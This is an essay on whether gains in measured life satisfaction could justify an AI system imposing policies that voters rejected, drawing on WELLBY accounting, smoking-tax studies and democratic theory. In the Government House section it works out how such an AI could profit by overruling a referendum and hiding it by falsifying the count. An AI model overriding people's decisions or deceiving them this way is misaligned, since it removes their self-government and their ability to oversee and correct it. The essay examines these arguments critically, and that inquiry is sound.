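# Whether raising a society's total reported happiness justifies an AI system in choosing policies people did not select

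## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Reported wellbeing, or reported happiness, is what people say in surveys about how their lives are going. Many governments collect it, and some use it to judge policies. If a training scheme leaves people more satisfied with their lives, for example, officials can count that as a benefit alongside higher wages. Officials estimate such effects, and politicians decide how to act on them. An AI system could take over both jobs. It could learn from years of survey answers which policies leave people more satisfied, predict the effects of new ones, and put the most promising into effect, even where voters had rejected them. The question is whether the increase in reported happiness would justify this.

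Some views of what government is for tend to support letting an AI system choose policies people did not select if this raises total reported happiness. On other views, no gain in happiness gives anyone a right to rule. Intermediate proposals would let an AI pursue a goal that people have set for it, or would only let it advise.

Here, a policy is a law, tax, programme or rule of government. Engineers also use the word for an AI's mapping from situations to actions, but calling that mapping a decision rule avoids confusion.

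### The survey question

British surveys measure life satisfaction by asking, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" People answer on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). The wording here is from *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), issued by HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, for civil servants who compare policies. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's statistics agency, has asked the question since April 2011, along with three others about whether the things people do feel worthwhile and how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday. Policy work mostly uses life satisfaction. According to the What Works Centre for Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy*, one advantage is that the question covers life as a whole and lets each person decide what counts in it.

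Analysts estimate how a policy affects happiness by comparing the answers of people who lived through some change with the answers of people who did not, rather than by asking people what the policy did for them. HM Treasury describes a study for Anglian Water in which researchers matched survey answers to flood records. Customers who had sewage flood into their homes reported satisfaction about half a point lower than a control group, though the researchers said unobserved factors might explain part of the gap. An AI that learned which policies make people happier would be making this kind of comparison on a far larger scale.

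Half a point is a lot for a national average, because these averages barely move. In *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026), the ONS put the UK average at 7.7 in early 2019, 7.3 in early 2021, during the pandemic, and 7.5 in early 2026. The World Wellbeing Movement's *UK Wellbeing Report* (2026) calls the loss of 0.2 points since 2019 "quite substantial" and compares it with the drop of about 0.7 that goes with losing a spouse or a job.

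Economists use the WELLBY, short for wellbeing-adjusted life year, to compare policies that affect different numbers of people for different lengths of time. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction, on a 0 to 10 scale, for one person for one year. Two people who each gain half a point for a year gain one WELLBY in total, as does one person who gains a quarter of a point for four years. HM Treasury values a WELLBY at £13,000, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000, in 2019 prices. At £13,000, a programme that raises participants' life satisfaction by 0.2 points is worth £2,600 per participant for each year the increase lasts.

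Adding up happiness scores requires two assumptions, which HM Treasury states explicitly. A step from 3 to 4 has to be worth as much as a step from 7 to 8, and a one-point change has to mean the same for everybody.

### Adding people up

Aggregate happiness is the sum, or the average, of reported wellbeing over everyone in a society. The two measures rank policies identically when the population is fixed, but can rank them differently when a policy changes the number of births. The economists Richard Layard and Jan-Emmanuel De Neve point out in *Wellbeing as the Goal for Society*, a chapter of their 2023 textbook, that a government trying to maximize the sum would find extra births one of its cheapest options. They leave births out of the calculation for that reason.

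A social welfare function is a rule that turns everyone's wellbeing into one number, so that outcomes can be put in order. The simplest just adds:

S = W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ

where W₁ is the first person's wellbeing and n is the number of people. Most policies have effects for years, so Layard and De Neve also add across time, and shrink each future year a little because the future is uncertain:

S* = Σᵢ Σₜ (1 − δ)ᵗ Wᵢₜ

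Here Wᵢₜ is the wellbeing of person i in year t, and δ is the yearly discount, set at about 1.5%. At that rate, a point of satisfaction ten years away counts for about 86% of a point today, and one fifty years away for about 47%. The AI would be trying to raise the long-run total of wellbeing, discounted in this way.

Adding up happiness scores takes no account of how happiness is distributed. Two people at 8 and 2 have the same total as two people at 5 and 5. Anyone who thinks the second situation is better needs a different function for combining the scores, such as one in which each further point counts for less the happier a person already is. The most extreme version, inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the happiness of the least happy person. Layard and De Neve accept that science cannot settle which of these functions to use. An instruction to "maximise happiness" is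 therefore incomplete until somebody picks one, which is a political decision.

All these functions share a feature philosophers call welfarism, meaning that how good an outcome is depends only on how well off people are in it. Whether people chose the outcome matters only if choosing it changes how they feel.

In the eighteenth century, the Scottish philosopher Francis Hutcheson proposed that governments should aim for the greatest total happiness. Jeremy Bentham made the idea famous by arguing that every action should be judged by its effect on everyone's happiness, and nineteenth-century economists mostly agreed. Then in 1932 Lionel Robbins declared that nobody could compare one person's happiness with another's. That meant economists could not add happiness up, and national income gradually took its place. Survey research from the 1980s on, much of it by the psychologist Edward Diener,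 made measuring happiness respectable again, and Layard has since argued that the greatest happiness should be the goal of government.

*Cost-Effectiveness and Policy Choice*, a later chapter of the textbook, describes how this would work in practice. A finance minister asks every department how many WELLBYs each of its proposals would produce and how much it would cost. The minister then funds the proposals with the most WELLBYs per dollar until the money runs out. Layard and De Neve note, however, that some of their colleagues would use the social welfare function to guide the choice of a constitution but not of individual policies.

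### Two policies

In an invented case, a region of one million adults holds a referendum between two policies, and policy A wins. An AI system predicts that A will raise everyone's satisfaction by 0.05 points for one year. It predicts that policy B, which lost, would raise satisfaction by 0.2 points for 800,000 people and lower it by 0.2 points for the other 200,000, also for one year.

| | Policy A (won) | Policy B (lost) |
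|---|---|---|
| The 800,000 | +0.05 each: 40,000 WELLBYs | +0.2 each: 160,000 WELLBYs |
| The 200,000 | +0.05 each: 10,000 WELLBYs | −0.2 each: −40,000 WELLBYs |
| Net total | 50,000 WELLBYs | 120,000 WELLBYs |
| Change in the average | +0.05 | +0.12 |

An AI that maximises the plain sum would choose B. At HM Treasury's price, the difference of 70,000 WELLBYs is worth £910 million, a large amount for a region of this size to give up. But each of the 200,000 people would lose as much reported happiness as the average Briton has since 2019, which is somewhat under a third of the drop associated with unemployment.

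If everyone had voted for the policy that the AI predicts would leave them more satisfied, B would have won the referendum by four to one. So many people who stood to gain from B must have voted for A or stayed at home. Perhaps they had not heard the prediction, or did not believe it. Perhaps they believed it but were unwilling to leave a fifth of their neighbours less satisfied, or wanted something from A that has little to do with satisfaction. The reason matters because overruling people who misjudged what B would do for them is different from overruling people who understood it and still said no.

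### A good policy and the right to impose it

Even if the prediction is right and B is the better policy, it does not follow that the AI may impose it. Similarly, a person has no right to move a neighbour's savings just because they would manage the money better.

Political philosophers distinguish these two matters as justification and legitimacy. Legitimacy is the right to make binding decisions for others, as distinct from the quality of the decisions. In *Justification and Legitimacy*, Simmons (1999) defines a state's legitimacy as the right to be the only one who imposes binding duties on a group of people, to have them comply, and to use force if they do not. Simmons agrees that a state that is lawful, stable and free of persecution is a good state, or at least not a bad one. But these qualities do not show that it has the kind of relationship with any particular person that would give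 it a right to rule them. Following John Locke, Simmons thinks that only people's actual consent can create such a relationship.

One can accept the distinction without accepting that last step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces it back to Plato, who separated the question of what the right political decisions are from the question of who should be in charge. (His answer to the second was epistocracy, rule by those who know best.) The entry also describes Philip Pettit's view that a just social order may be imposed improperly and that a legitimate state may fail to produce a just one. In the example, B could be the better policy and the region could still have every right to adopt A, with nobody having the right to force B through.

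Bentham would have connected the two matters more closely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a law is legitimate if it contributes to the happiness of the citizens. A related position, instrumentalism about democracy, is that democracy is justified only by the results it produces. People who hold these views can say that once B has turned out to be better, there is little left to ask. That is a substantial claim and needs an argument. The word "justified" makes it easy to move from "B is the better policy" to "the AI may impose B" without noticing the step.

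Following Max Weber, social scientists often use "legitimate" in another sense, calling a government legitimate if its subjects believe it is. Simmons objects that a state could then make itself legitimate by indoctrination. The objection is stronger here because a system skilled at making people feel satisfied might well make them feel satisfied with the system. For this question, the legitimacy that matters is an actual right, whatever people feel about it.

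What the AI would override is self-government, meaning people's joint control, as equals, over the policies that bind them.

### Advice, delegation and AI rule

The AI's role determines how much self-government is at stake. Under **advice**, the AI recommends and people decide. British civil servants already work this way under the *Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on comparing options for public spending and regulation. They estimate costs and benefits, name a preferred option and present it to politicians or other decision makers, who set the objectives and make the choice. The *Green Book* also warns against treating a single summary figure as the whole answer. An AI in this role would report that B would produce 70,000 more WELLBYs than A, and the region could still keep A.

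Under **delegation**, people set the goal and the AI chooses the policies. The region might have passed a law some years ago requiring the AI to raise average life satisfaction and giving it power over certain taxes and services. If the AI now puts B into effect, it can cite that law, while its critics can cite the referendum. Both are decisions by the same people, and which one prevails depends on the terms of the delegation: whether the law covered this kind of policy, whether a later vote overrides it, and whether people can take the power back.

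**AI rule** is the arrangement in which the AI chooses without authorisation. It is still AI rule if the AI aims only at people's happiness and is right about B. Delegation can also become AI rule if people withdraw the AI's authority and it carries on as before.

### Where the disagreement lies

The first moral dispute is whether good results can ever give a right to rule or whether that right has to come from the people who live under the decisions, and how far they would confer it by delegating those decisions. The second is whether the 200,000 have a complaint that no gain to the other 800,000 can cancel.

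Much of the rest is factual. Survey answers may be a poor guide to what a government should aim at. The AI may be unable to predict what B would do before anyone has tried it. Even a good measure may become unreliable once a powerful system starts to aim at it, since statistical relationships tend to break down when people use them for control (Goodhart's law). People may also get some of their wellbeing from how decisions are made, apart from what is decided, which economists call procedural utility. If they do, imposing B would reduce wellbeing in a way that the figure of 120,000 leaves out.

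## The case that more reported happiness is justification enough

The most direct defence of putting policy B into effect is that people would be happier under it and that nothing else counts. Spelled out, the defence has five premises:

1. What makes a policy good is the wellbeing of the people it affects.
2. People's own reports are the best evidence of their wellbeing.
3. Voters are poor at choosing the policies that do best by this standard.
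4. An AI system could choose better ones.
5. Democracy is worth having only for its results.

Together these five claims seem to imply that the AI should choose, but they come from different people, and hardly anyone has defended all of them. Happiness economists argue that wellbeing is the standard and that surveys can measure it, but they mostly take elections for granted. The best-known critics of voters were not thinking of replacing them with a machine.

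### Happiness as the standard

*Wellbeing as the Goal for Society* starts from Aristotle's idea that people want most things for the sake of something else. Layard and De Neve treat wealth, health and good relationships as good because they add to wellbeing, which is good in itself. They also want plenty of rights, especially for minorities, but as laws that legislators pass to prevent misery. The only natural right they accept is that each person's feelings count equally. On their view, then, a right to vote has to be justified by its effect on happiness.

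The philosopher Robert Nozick tested this view with an imaginary machine that gives people any experience they like. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, because they want their lives to be real. Layard and De Neve ask instead whether somebody already enjoying the machine would leave it for solitary confinement in a rat-infested cell. Presumably they would not, but this shows only that feelings matter a great deal, which Nozick could accept. Layard and De Neve also think it may be hard to object to a drug that improves mood and has no bad side effects. An AI that shared their view and could invent such a drug might use it instead of policies like B.

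*A Happy Choice* (Frijters, Clark and colleagues, including Layard, 2019) argues that people should judge how well their own lives are going, by rating their life satisfaction in surveys. Friends, relatives and interviewers who rate a person's happiness tend to agree with the person's own answer. The answers also predict behaviour. Dissatisfied workers are more likely to quit, and unhappily married people are more likely to split up. People whose wellbeing fell most when they lost their jobs were the quickest to leave unemployment. The paper lists several doubts about the scale itself, but favours starting with an imperfect measure and improving it, as health services did with the quality-adjusted life year, which combines length of life with health.

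They also defend the measure on moral grounds, saying it takes individuals "seriously as political agents". People reporting their life satisfaction decide for themselves what matters to a good life, whereas the usual alternative is an index in which experts decide how much literacy, income or life expectancy contributes.

This does respect people, but in a limited way. In the survey they judge their lives, not the policy. Someone in the region might report a satisfaction of 8 and vote against B, and the AI would use the 8 and disregard the vote. Frijters and colleagues do not go that far. They say in a footnote that it is important that people agree, to a reasonable extent, that their government is there for their combined wellbeing, and only then would they judge policies purely by results. They also leave the size of the total budget to elected politicians.

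### Whether voters choose what makes them happy

Critics of voters usually say that they know little and have no reason to learn more. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan compared how the American public and professional economists answered a 1996 survey about the economy. The public was more suspicious of markets and foreign trade, keener to preserve existing jobs, and more pessimistic. Differences in income, job security and political outlook did not explain the gap. Random mistakes would cancel out among millions of voters, but these mistakes lean in the same direction. Caplan's explanation is that one vote almost never decides an election, so a voter can hold on to a comforting false belief without being worse off.

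The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels doubt that voters can even be counted on to throw out a government that has served them badly. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), they argue that most people vote out of loyalty to a party or social group, and that those who do judge the government's record punish it for droughts and floods. In their best-known example, Woodrow Wilson lost votes along the New Jersey shore in 1916 after a series of shark attacks. In 2018, Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall examined many more shark attacks and found little evidence that they affect elections. This weakens the example, but the wider argument does not depend on it.

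In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that people have the same complaint against laws imposed by an ignorant majority as a defendant has against a jury that convicts without having followed the trial. He would like to see experiments with epistocracy, such as giving extra votes to people who pass a test of political knowledge.

All of these writers judge voters by their knowledge or reasoning, which is a different standard from happiness. Caplan considers it an error to value preserving jobs over producing more. But in the British estimates that Frijters and colleagues collect, moving from work into unemployment lowers life satisfaction by 0.46 points, while doubling a household's income raises it by only 0.14. Voters who worry about jobs may understand happiness better than the economists who correct them, though these estimates are for individuals and do not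 show how protecting jobs affects a whole economy. Frijters and colleagues also cite a study by Ward in which wellbeing predicted votes for the incumbent government better than the state of the economy did. So voters seem to reward governments under which they are happy, although Achen and Bartels could reply that events outside a government's control, such as droughts, also make people unhappy.

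A better argument for the premise is that people misjudge their own future happiness. On election day in 1994, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked Texans how they would feel a month later if their candidate for governor lost. The loser's supporters were happier than they had expected. A voter who picks A because life under B sounds unbearable may be making the same mistake.

People also pass up happiness for reasons other than misprediction. Frijters and colleagues describe an experiment by Benjamin and others, who offered people hypothetical choices, such as more income with less sleep, and asked which option would make them happier and which they would choose. In 16 of the 17 choices, no more than a quarter of people went against their own prediction. Expected happiness was by far the best predictor of what people chose, but other factors, such as control over one's life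 and a sense of purpose, also mattered a little. Some of the people who chose the less happy option had presumably made no error and simply wanted something else. The AI could not tell from a vote for A whether the voter had made an error or wanted something other than happiness.

Evidence about smokers comes closer to supporting the premise. Gruber and Mullainathan (2002), in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?*, report that 56% of American high-school seniors who smoked said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31% of that group had quit by then.

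### What cigarette taxes do to smokers

Cigarette taxes might make smokers happier, even though smokers pay them and may well vote against them. That depends on why people smoke.

According to the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, smokers weigh the pleasure against the later harm, including addiction, and stick to their plans. If so, a tax can only hurt them, since anyone who would be better off smoking less could already have cut down. Gruber and Botond Kőszegi think smokers give the present extra weight. These smokers multiply the value of something k years away by βdᵏ, where d is the ordinary yearly discount factor and β is below 1, while Becker and Murphy's smokers would multiply it by dᵏ.

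Suppose a cigarette gives pleasure worth 6 and later does harm worth 10, with β at 0.5 and the ordinary discount ignored. When thinking about next month, the smoker halves both figures, to 3 and 5, and resolves not to smoke. When the day comes, the smoker still halves the harm but counts the pleasure in full, and smokes because 6 is more than 5. A tax that reduces the pleasure by 2 would bring it down to 4, which is less than 5, so the smoker would keep the resolution.

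Both theories predict that people smoke less when the tax goes up, so sales figures cannot decide between them. Gruber and Mullainathan tried happiness surveys. They used answers from about 36,000 Americans between 1973 and 1998 and 100,000 Canadians between 1985 and 1998, a period in which states and provinces changed their taxes at different times. Comparing smokers before and after a tax rise would mislead, because some smokers quit. So the researchers used age, income, education and other traits to estimate how likely each person was to smoke. In outline, they then fitted this equation:

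U = a·T + b·P + c·(T × P) + other factors

U is the chance that someone reports being unhappy, T is the tax in dollars per pack, and P is the estimated probability that the person smokes. If c is negative, a tax rise reduces unhappiness more among likely smokers than among other people.

The estimate of c was −0.156 in the United States and −0.048 in Canada. A 10-cent rise in the American tax was associated with a fall of about 1.6 percentage points in unhappiness among likely smokers, relative to people with no chance of smoking. About 15% of American smokers reported being unhappy to begin with. The tax may have made non-smokers slightly unhappier (a was 0.032, not statistically significant), but even allowing for this, unhappiness among smokers fell by about 1.2 points.

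These effects are very large. By Gruber and Mullainathan's comparison, a 50-cent tax would do as much for a likely American smoker's happiness as moving from the bottom quarter of incomes to the top. They also checked other explanations. Taxes on beer and petrol and general sales taxes showed no similar benefit, so the way governments spent the revenue was probably not the cause. If the benefit had gone to smokers' spouses, married people should have gained more than single people, but in Canada they gained less. The Canadian samples were also large enough to compare consecutive surveys, and unhappiness among likely smokers had already fallen from one survey to the next. But the surveys were at least a year apart, so some smokers could have quit and begun to feel better in that time.

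*Smoking Bans, Cigarette Prices and Life Satisfaction* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2015) found the opposite in Europe. It covered 629,930 people in 40 countries and regions between 1990 and 2011, and also used each person's estimated chance of smoking. For someone certain to smoke, a 50% rise in cigarette prices was associated with a fall in life satisfaction of about 0.09 points on a four-point scale. There was no clear change for people with no chance of smoking.

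Odermatt and Stutzer also found that bans on smoking in workplaces, bars and restaurants made little difference to satisfaction on average. But satisfaction rose by about 0.09 points among people who resembled smokers who had recently tried and failed to quit. That fits a theory in which seeing other people smoke sets off a craving so strong that a person will pay whatever a cigarette costs. A ban, unlike a tax, removes that trigger. The finding is less secure than the one about prices, because the gain shrinks to about 0.05 points and loses statistical significance when the analysis allows each group of people its own trend over time.

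Nobody has explained why the two continents differ. Odermatt and Stutzer suggest that the North American study left out smoking bans and other measures that may have accompanied higher taxes. But when they closely followed its methods with their own data, they did not get the same result. They speculate that smoking carries more stigma in North America, so people there gain more from quitting. They also describe two other studies, which do not settle the question. Brodeur found that taxes in the United States affected smokers' satisfaction no differently from other people's. In Britain, Leicester and Levell found that smokers gained relative to non-smokers, but non-smokers lost, so it is unclear whether smokers gained at all.

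An AI that learned from Gruber and Mullainathan's data would raise the tax, while one that learned from Odermatt and Stutzer's would choose a ban. Neither study counts the extra years people live if they smoke less. A long-run total of WELLBYs should include those years, and including them might make the tax the better choice even in Europe.

Even if Gruber and Mullainathan are right, their result is hard to use as a reason to overrule voters. In the model that best fits it, the smokers who gain from a higher tax know they have a problem with self-control and welcome the help, so they could vote for the tax. The AI would have to overrule the smokers who do not recognise the problem, and Gruber and Mullainathan say a higher tax would leave these smokers worse off in their own view.

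### Handing the choice to an AI

In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, Sætra (2020) asks what would follow if an AI were better than people at choosing policies. Sætra argues that a society should adopt whichever policies do best by its own fundamental values, and assumes without proof that AI is better at finding those policies in some areas. Until that assumption comes true, Sætra writes, readers can treat the paper as null and void. Whether an AI could learn which policies raise happiness is a separate question.

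Sætra sets technical matters aside by imagining a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People give it goals and constraints, and it returns policies. It has clearly outperformed human experts in rigorous tests, with no major errors so far, but nobody can work out how it reasons. Sætra asks whether a society should use it.

Sætra considers five objections, and mostly answers them by comparing the box with governments as they are:

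- **People need politics to flourish.** Few of them take much part in it now, and some philosophers rank a life of leisure higher.
- **A government needs participation to be legitimate.** Hobbes and the instrumentalists disagree, and people could still take part in debates about values.
- **Machines should not make decisions that affect people's wellbeing.** Taken literally, this would also rule out automatic brakes.
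- **Nobody can follow the AI's reasoning.** Politicians already depend on experts whose reasoning they cannot follow, and can judge them by results.
- **Nobody is accountable for what a machine decides.** The law could hold its makers responsible, or a human council could answer for it.

The reply about legitimacy is the weakest. Sætra words the objection as a claim that people "will not deem" a government legitimate unless they participate in it. That is legitimacy in Weber's sense, which a popular AI could have without any right to rule. Sætra's main point about the right itself is that some philosophers do not think it depends on participation.

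The comparison between an opaque AI and existing governments also has limits, because voters can remove a finance minister even if they cannot follow the ministry's models. Sætra seems to recognise this and attaches conditions to the defence. People must still decide the society's fundamental values and goals democratically. A human council must supervise the AI, and somebody must watch for bias and unintended effects. People must be able to scale the AI back if they want to, and there must be a way to intervene when it fails, as many machine-learning models did when Covid-19 changed the behaviour they had learned from.

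Sætra also hopes that people could help design the AI. The model for this is WeBuildAI, a project in which people helped design an algorithm for a service that transports donated food. The service became more efficient, and people saw the outcome as fairer.

Because all this describes delegation, Sætra's AI could put B into effect only if people had already made life satisfaction their goal, and a referendum result against B would be some evidence that they had not. The division of labour is also hard to maintain, since Sætra accepts that technical questions are political too. Many voters would see a question of values in whether 200,000 people should become less satisfied so that 800,000 can become more satisfied, even though it might look like a detail of B's design.

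### Democracy as a means

Anyone who wants the AI to rule without people's permission has to deny that this permission matters in itself. Instrumentalists about democracy do deny it, rejecting what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls intrinsic justifications of democracy, which appeal to values inherent in the method, such as treating people as equals. Richard Arneson (2003), in *Debate: Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy*, holds that democracy is legitimate, when it is, because over time it produces better consequences for people than any feasible alternative.

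This view rests on the idea that a vote is a small share of power over other people. Parents have power over their children because it is good for the children, and Arneson thinks power over fellow citizens needs the same sort of justification. He still supports democracy. According to the summary at adambrown.info, *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004) accepts that the evidence favours democracy as a way of reaching just decisions, but treats this advantage as contingent and uncertain. On this view, democracy would no longer be justified if a better system became available.

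Arneson, however, compares whole systems of government over time, while the case for B concerns a single policy. Suppose an AI in charge of the region gained 70,000 WELLBYs every year compared with what voters would have chosen. Suppose also that each year it had some chance of going badly wrong and lowering the satisfaction of each of the million adults by one point for ten years. That disaster would lose 10 million WELLBYs, so a yearly risk above 0.7% would outweigh the gain. These figures are invented, and democracies have disasters too. But voters can remove a government that is ruining their lives, so an instrumentalist has to consider who could remove the AI.

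Instrumentalism also leaves open which results count. Someone could value democracy only as a means and still want it to produce liberty or justice as well as reported happiness. The argument for AI rule works only if reported happiness is the sole result that matters, and even then David Estlund would object that being right does not give anyone the authority to rule.

### Mill's case for taking part

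John Stuart Mill judged governments by their effects on wellbeing and still wanted people to help run them. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he imagines a despot who means well, sees everything and governs competently. He worried that the despot's subjects, with no say in public affairs, would stop thinking about them and gradually lose the energy and intelligence on which a society's progress depends. He also thought the powerful are liable to overlook people who cannot stand up for their own interests.

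Supporters of the AI answer the worry about overlooked interests by saying that surveys reach people who never speak up, and that an AI that maximises the total has to count them. But being counted doesn't give people the power to stop a policy. In the example, the AI goes ahead with the policy even though its calculation includes exactly how much the 200,000 stand to lose.

The effect on people's character is harder to fit into the calculation. Mill thought some pleasures better than others, and would not have accepted contented passivity as a good life, even if people reported an average satisfaction of 8 out of 10. Layard and De Neve reject this ranking of pleasures as a confusion of means with ends. They think a sense of purpose is valuable because it makes people happier. They would therefore count passivity as a harm only if it lowered satisfaction, which is part of the factual question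 of whether having a say makes people happier.

Sætra accepts that people learn from taking part in politics, and thinks projects like WeBuildAI could preserve this benefit without making policies worse. Perhaps they could under delegation, but under AI rule, people who had seen the AI set aside their referendum would have little reason to take part in anything else.

### "Government House" utilitarianism

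Mill made an exception to his principle of liberty for peoples he called barbarians, whom he thought a despot could rightly govern for their own improvement. He worked for the East India Company for most of his career. Bernard Williams later criticized utilitarians in general by comparing them to colonial administrators. His term "Government House utilitarianism", named after the governor's residence, describes an arrangement in which rulers act on a principle they do not disclose to the ruled.

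Williams's main target was the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought that an enlightened few might be right to do things for the general happiness that they should not recommend in public. Sidgwick added that this opinion should itself be kept fairly secret. Ordinary people would keep following simple moral rules, while the few would know what the rules were for and when to break them. Williams objected to a society in which one group manages the other and the arrangement depends on most people not understanding it.

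An AI that maximises happiness could end up in the same position even if it had no preference for secrecy. Suppose that people who learned that the AI had overruled their referendum would each lose 0.08 points of satisfaction for a year. Across a million adults, that is 80,000 WELLBYs, which would reduce the gain from B from 120,000 to 40,000, less than the 50,000 from A. The AI would then have reason not to impose B openly. But it could still get the full 120,000 by hiding that it had overruled the vote, for instance by falsifying the count, and it would gain more from this deception the more people minded being overruled.

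Utilitarians can reply that deception usually lowers expected wellbeing. If exposure would lower every adult's score by half a point for a year, a total loss of 500,000 WELLBYs, hiding B beats adopting A only when the chance of exposure is below 14%. For human officials with many colleagues and a free press, the chance is often higher. The reply is weaker for an AI that is better at keeping secrets, because exposure is less likely.

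A more ambitious reply is that people are happier in a society with firm rules. Layard and De Neve use this argument, citing the philosopher R. M. Hare, when they discuss whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a train from killing five people. They ask how millions of people would feel about their lives if such acts became acceptable. The same reasoning supports a rule against falsifying referendums. But they also say that utilitarianism helps people decide when to break a rule, as when someone lies to protect a Jew hiding from the Nazis. An AI that decides for itself when to break the referendum rule is again open to Williams's Government House objection. A rule that the AI may never break, and that covers overruling votes as well as falsifying them, would answer that objection, but it would also prevent the AI from imposing B.

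Robert Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), argues that utilitarianism works best in government. Officials make general rules for large numbers of strangers and have to publish them so that people can plan around them, which leaves less room for secret exceptions. Frijters and colleagues similarly propose a public list of the estimated effects of policies and circumstances on life satisfaction, which critics can challenge with better estimates. An AI could work from such a list. But the list would show people only how the AI had reached its prediction about B, and they might understand that prediction and still want A.

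In *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer accept Sidgwick's conclusion that it can be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, though they expect such cases to be rare. This view is consistent, but if the region's voters knew that the AI reasoned this way, they would have little reason to trust its assurance that it had respected their vote.

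## The case that better results give no right to rule

Suppose an AI predicts the effects of policies correctly, aims only at people's happiness, and will never go badly wrong. It openly announces that it is putting policy B into effect although the region voted for A. This AI is harder to object to than one that deceives people or might one day go badly wrong, but if better results give no right to rule, it still does something wrong.

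On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office published his appeal as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A month earlier, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that people must oversee decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* that he also thought giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility.

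The danger Burnham describes is a reason to control an AI that might go wrong. Several philosophical arguments would apply even to an AI that never went wrong.

### Knowing best and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority*, David Estlund (2007) calls the inference that whoever knows best should rule the "expert/boss fallacy". Estlund accepts that some policies are better than others and that some people are better at telling which, but still asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon knows far more than the patient, yet the surgeon's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

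Most people have never consented to their government, so Estlund looks for another basis for political authority. He proposes that a justification for ruling people must be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. People who think their own race should rule the others will reject any principle of equality, but their view does not qualify, so Estlund gives their objection no weight. A mistaken view can still qualify. Suppose one religion is true, and its followers know what God wants the law to be. People who reasonably doubt this are wrong, but the believers still have no right to coerce them on the basis of the religion.

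An AI that imposes B to raise reported happiness is in the same position as the believers. Someone in the region may accept all the AI's predictions and still reasonably think that a government should care more about liberty, or about the fifth of the population who would lose. So the extra 70,000 WELLBYs do not justify forcing B on people who hold that view, even if welfarism is true.

Estlund also has to explain why a vote does any better. Fairness is not enough, because tossing a coin between A and B would be just as fair and much cheaper. It would treat everyone equally, since nobody could influence the result. Estlund adds that a vote has some tendency to get the answer right, and he compares it to a jury trial. A jailer should not free a convict just because he privately thinks the jury made a mistake. But if juries convicted people at random, he would have little reason to respect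 their verdicts. In the same way, a vote for A can bind the region even if B was the better policy. Other procedures might find the better policy more often, but Estlund thinks democracy does best among those that all qualified points of view can accept.

The result of the test then depends on which points of view qualify. Bryan Caplan, debating Estlund in Cato Unbound, suggested in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that the test comes close to a circular defence of democracy. Caplan's own doubts about voters seem at least as reasonable as other people's doubts about economists, and if reasonable doubts are enough to deny economists the right to rule, they should also deny it to majorities.

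Estlund replies that epistocracy needs an additional justification. In a passage that Landa and Pevnick (2019) quote, he agrees that a majority rules over the minority, but says that epistocracy also relies on "invidious comparisons" between citizens. Giving everyone one vote does not require anyone to accept that their neighbour has better judgement. This objection works well against a plan to give graduates extra votes, but less well against an AI, which could claim to judge better than everybody without ranking any citizen above another.

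A long record of success might make it unreasonable to doubt the AI's competence. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Estlund on Epistocracy* that Estlund's argument does not rule out every form of epistocracy, and rule by an AI whose predictions had come true for decades might be one of the forms that remain. People could still reasonably disagree about whether happiness is the right goal.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, think that certainty could remove even this obstacle, because knowing for certain what ought to be done would justify authority and coercion. They think democracy is needed because reasonable people disagree and nobody has such knowledge. In Estlund's religious example, by contrast, the believers are right and still may not rule. Both positions count against the AI unless somebody proves that governments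 should maximise happiness, in which case only Estlund's still would.

### People who lose the vote

Suppose all one million adults voted and A won by 52% to 48%. Then 480,000 people have to live under a policy they voted against. They did not choose A, just as the other 520,000 would not have chosen B if the AI had imposed it.

In *The Bossy Majority*, Caplan (2006) argues that a panel of economists that stopped voters from imposing a tariff would be preventing the majority from bossing consumers around. He adds that if it is arrogant to boss people around because one knows better, it is even more arrogant to do so without knowing better. In *On Bosses*, Estlund (2006) concedes that majorities boss people too. He replies that his original claim allowed for legitimate bosses and denied only that "because I know best" is a good enough reason to be one.

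A later paper by Estlund, *Epistocratic Paternalism* (2019), explains more exactly how majority rule differs from rule by experts. It argues that people in a democracy are still subject to the will of others, but symmetrically, because nobody has legal power over another person that the other person does not also have over them. The 480,000 lost to people whose votes counted as much as their own, whereas the AI has power over both groups and neither has any over it.

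This symmetry does little for some minorities. If the same group loses every vote for thirty years, its members have equal formal power but no real influence. They might reasonably prefer an AI that gives their happiness full weight. But an AI that adds up happiness will also sometimes decide against a minority, as it does with the 200,000 who lose under B, and unlike people who lose a vote, they could not look for allies to help them win the next one.

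### Equality that people can see

The philosopher Thomas Christiano starts from the idea that everyone's interests matter equally. But people disagree about what is in their interests and how to weigh them. They also tend to understand their own lives better than other people's, and to mistake what suits them for what is fair. So if one person decides what equal treatment requires, others have good reason to suspect that the decision favours that person's interests or outlook. Christiano concludes in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that a society has to give everyone an equal say, because that is a form of equality they can all recognise despite their disagreements. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, summarises the requirement as treating people as equals in ways they can recognise as equal treatment.

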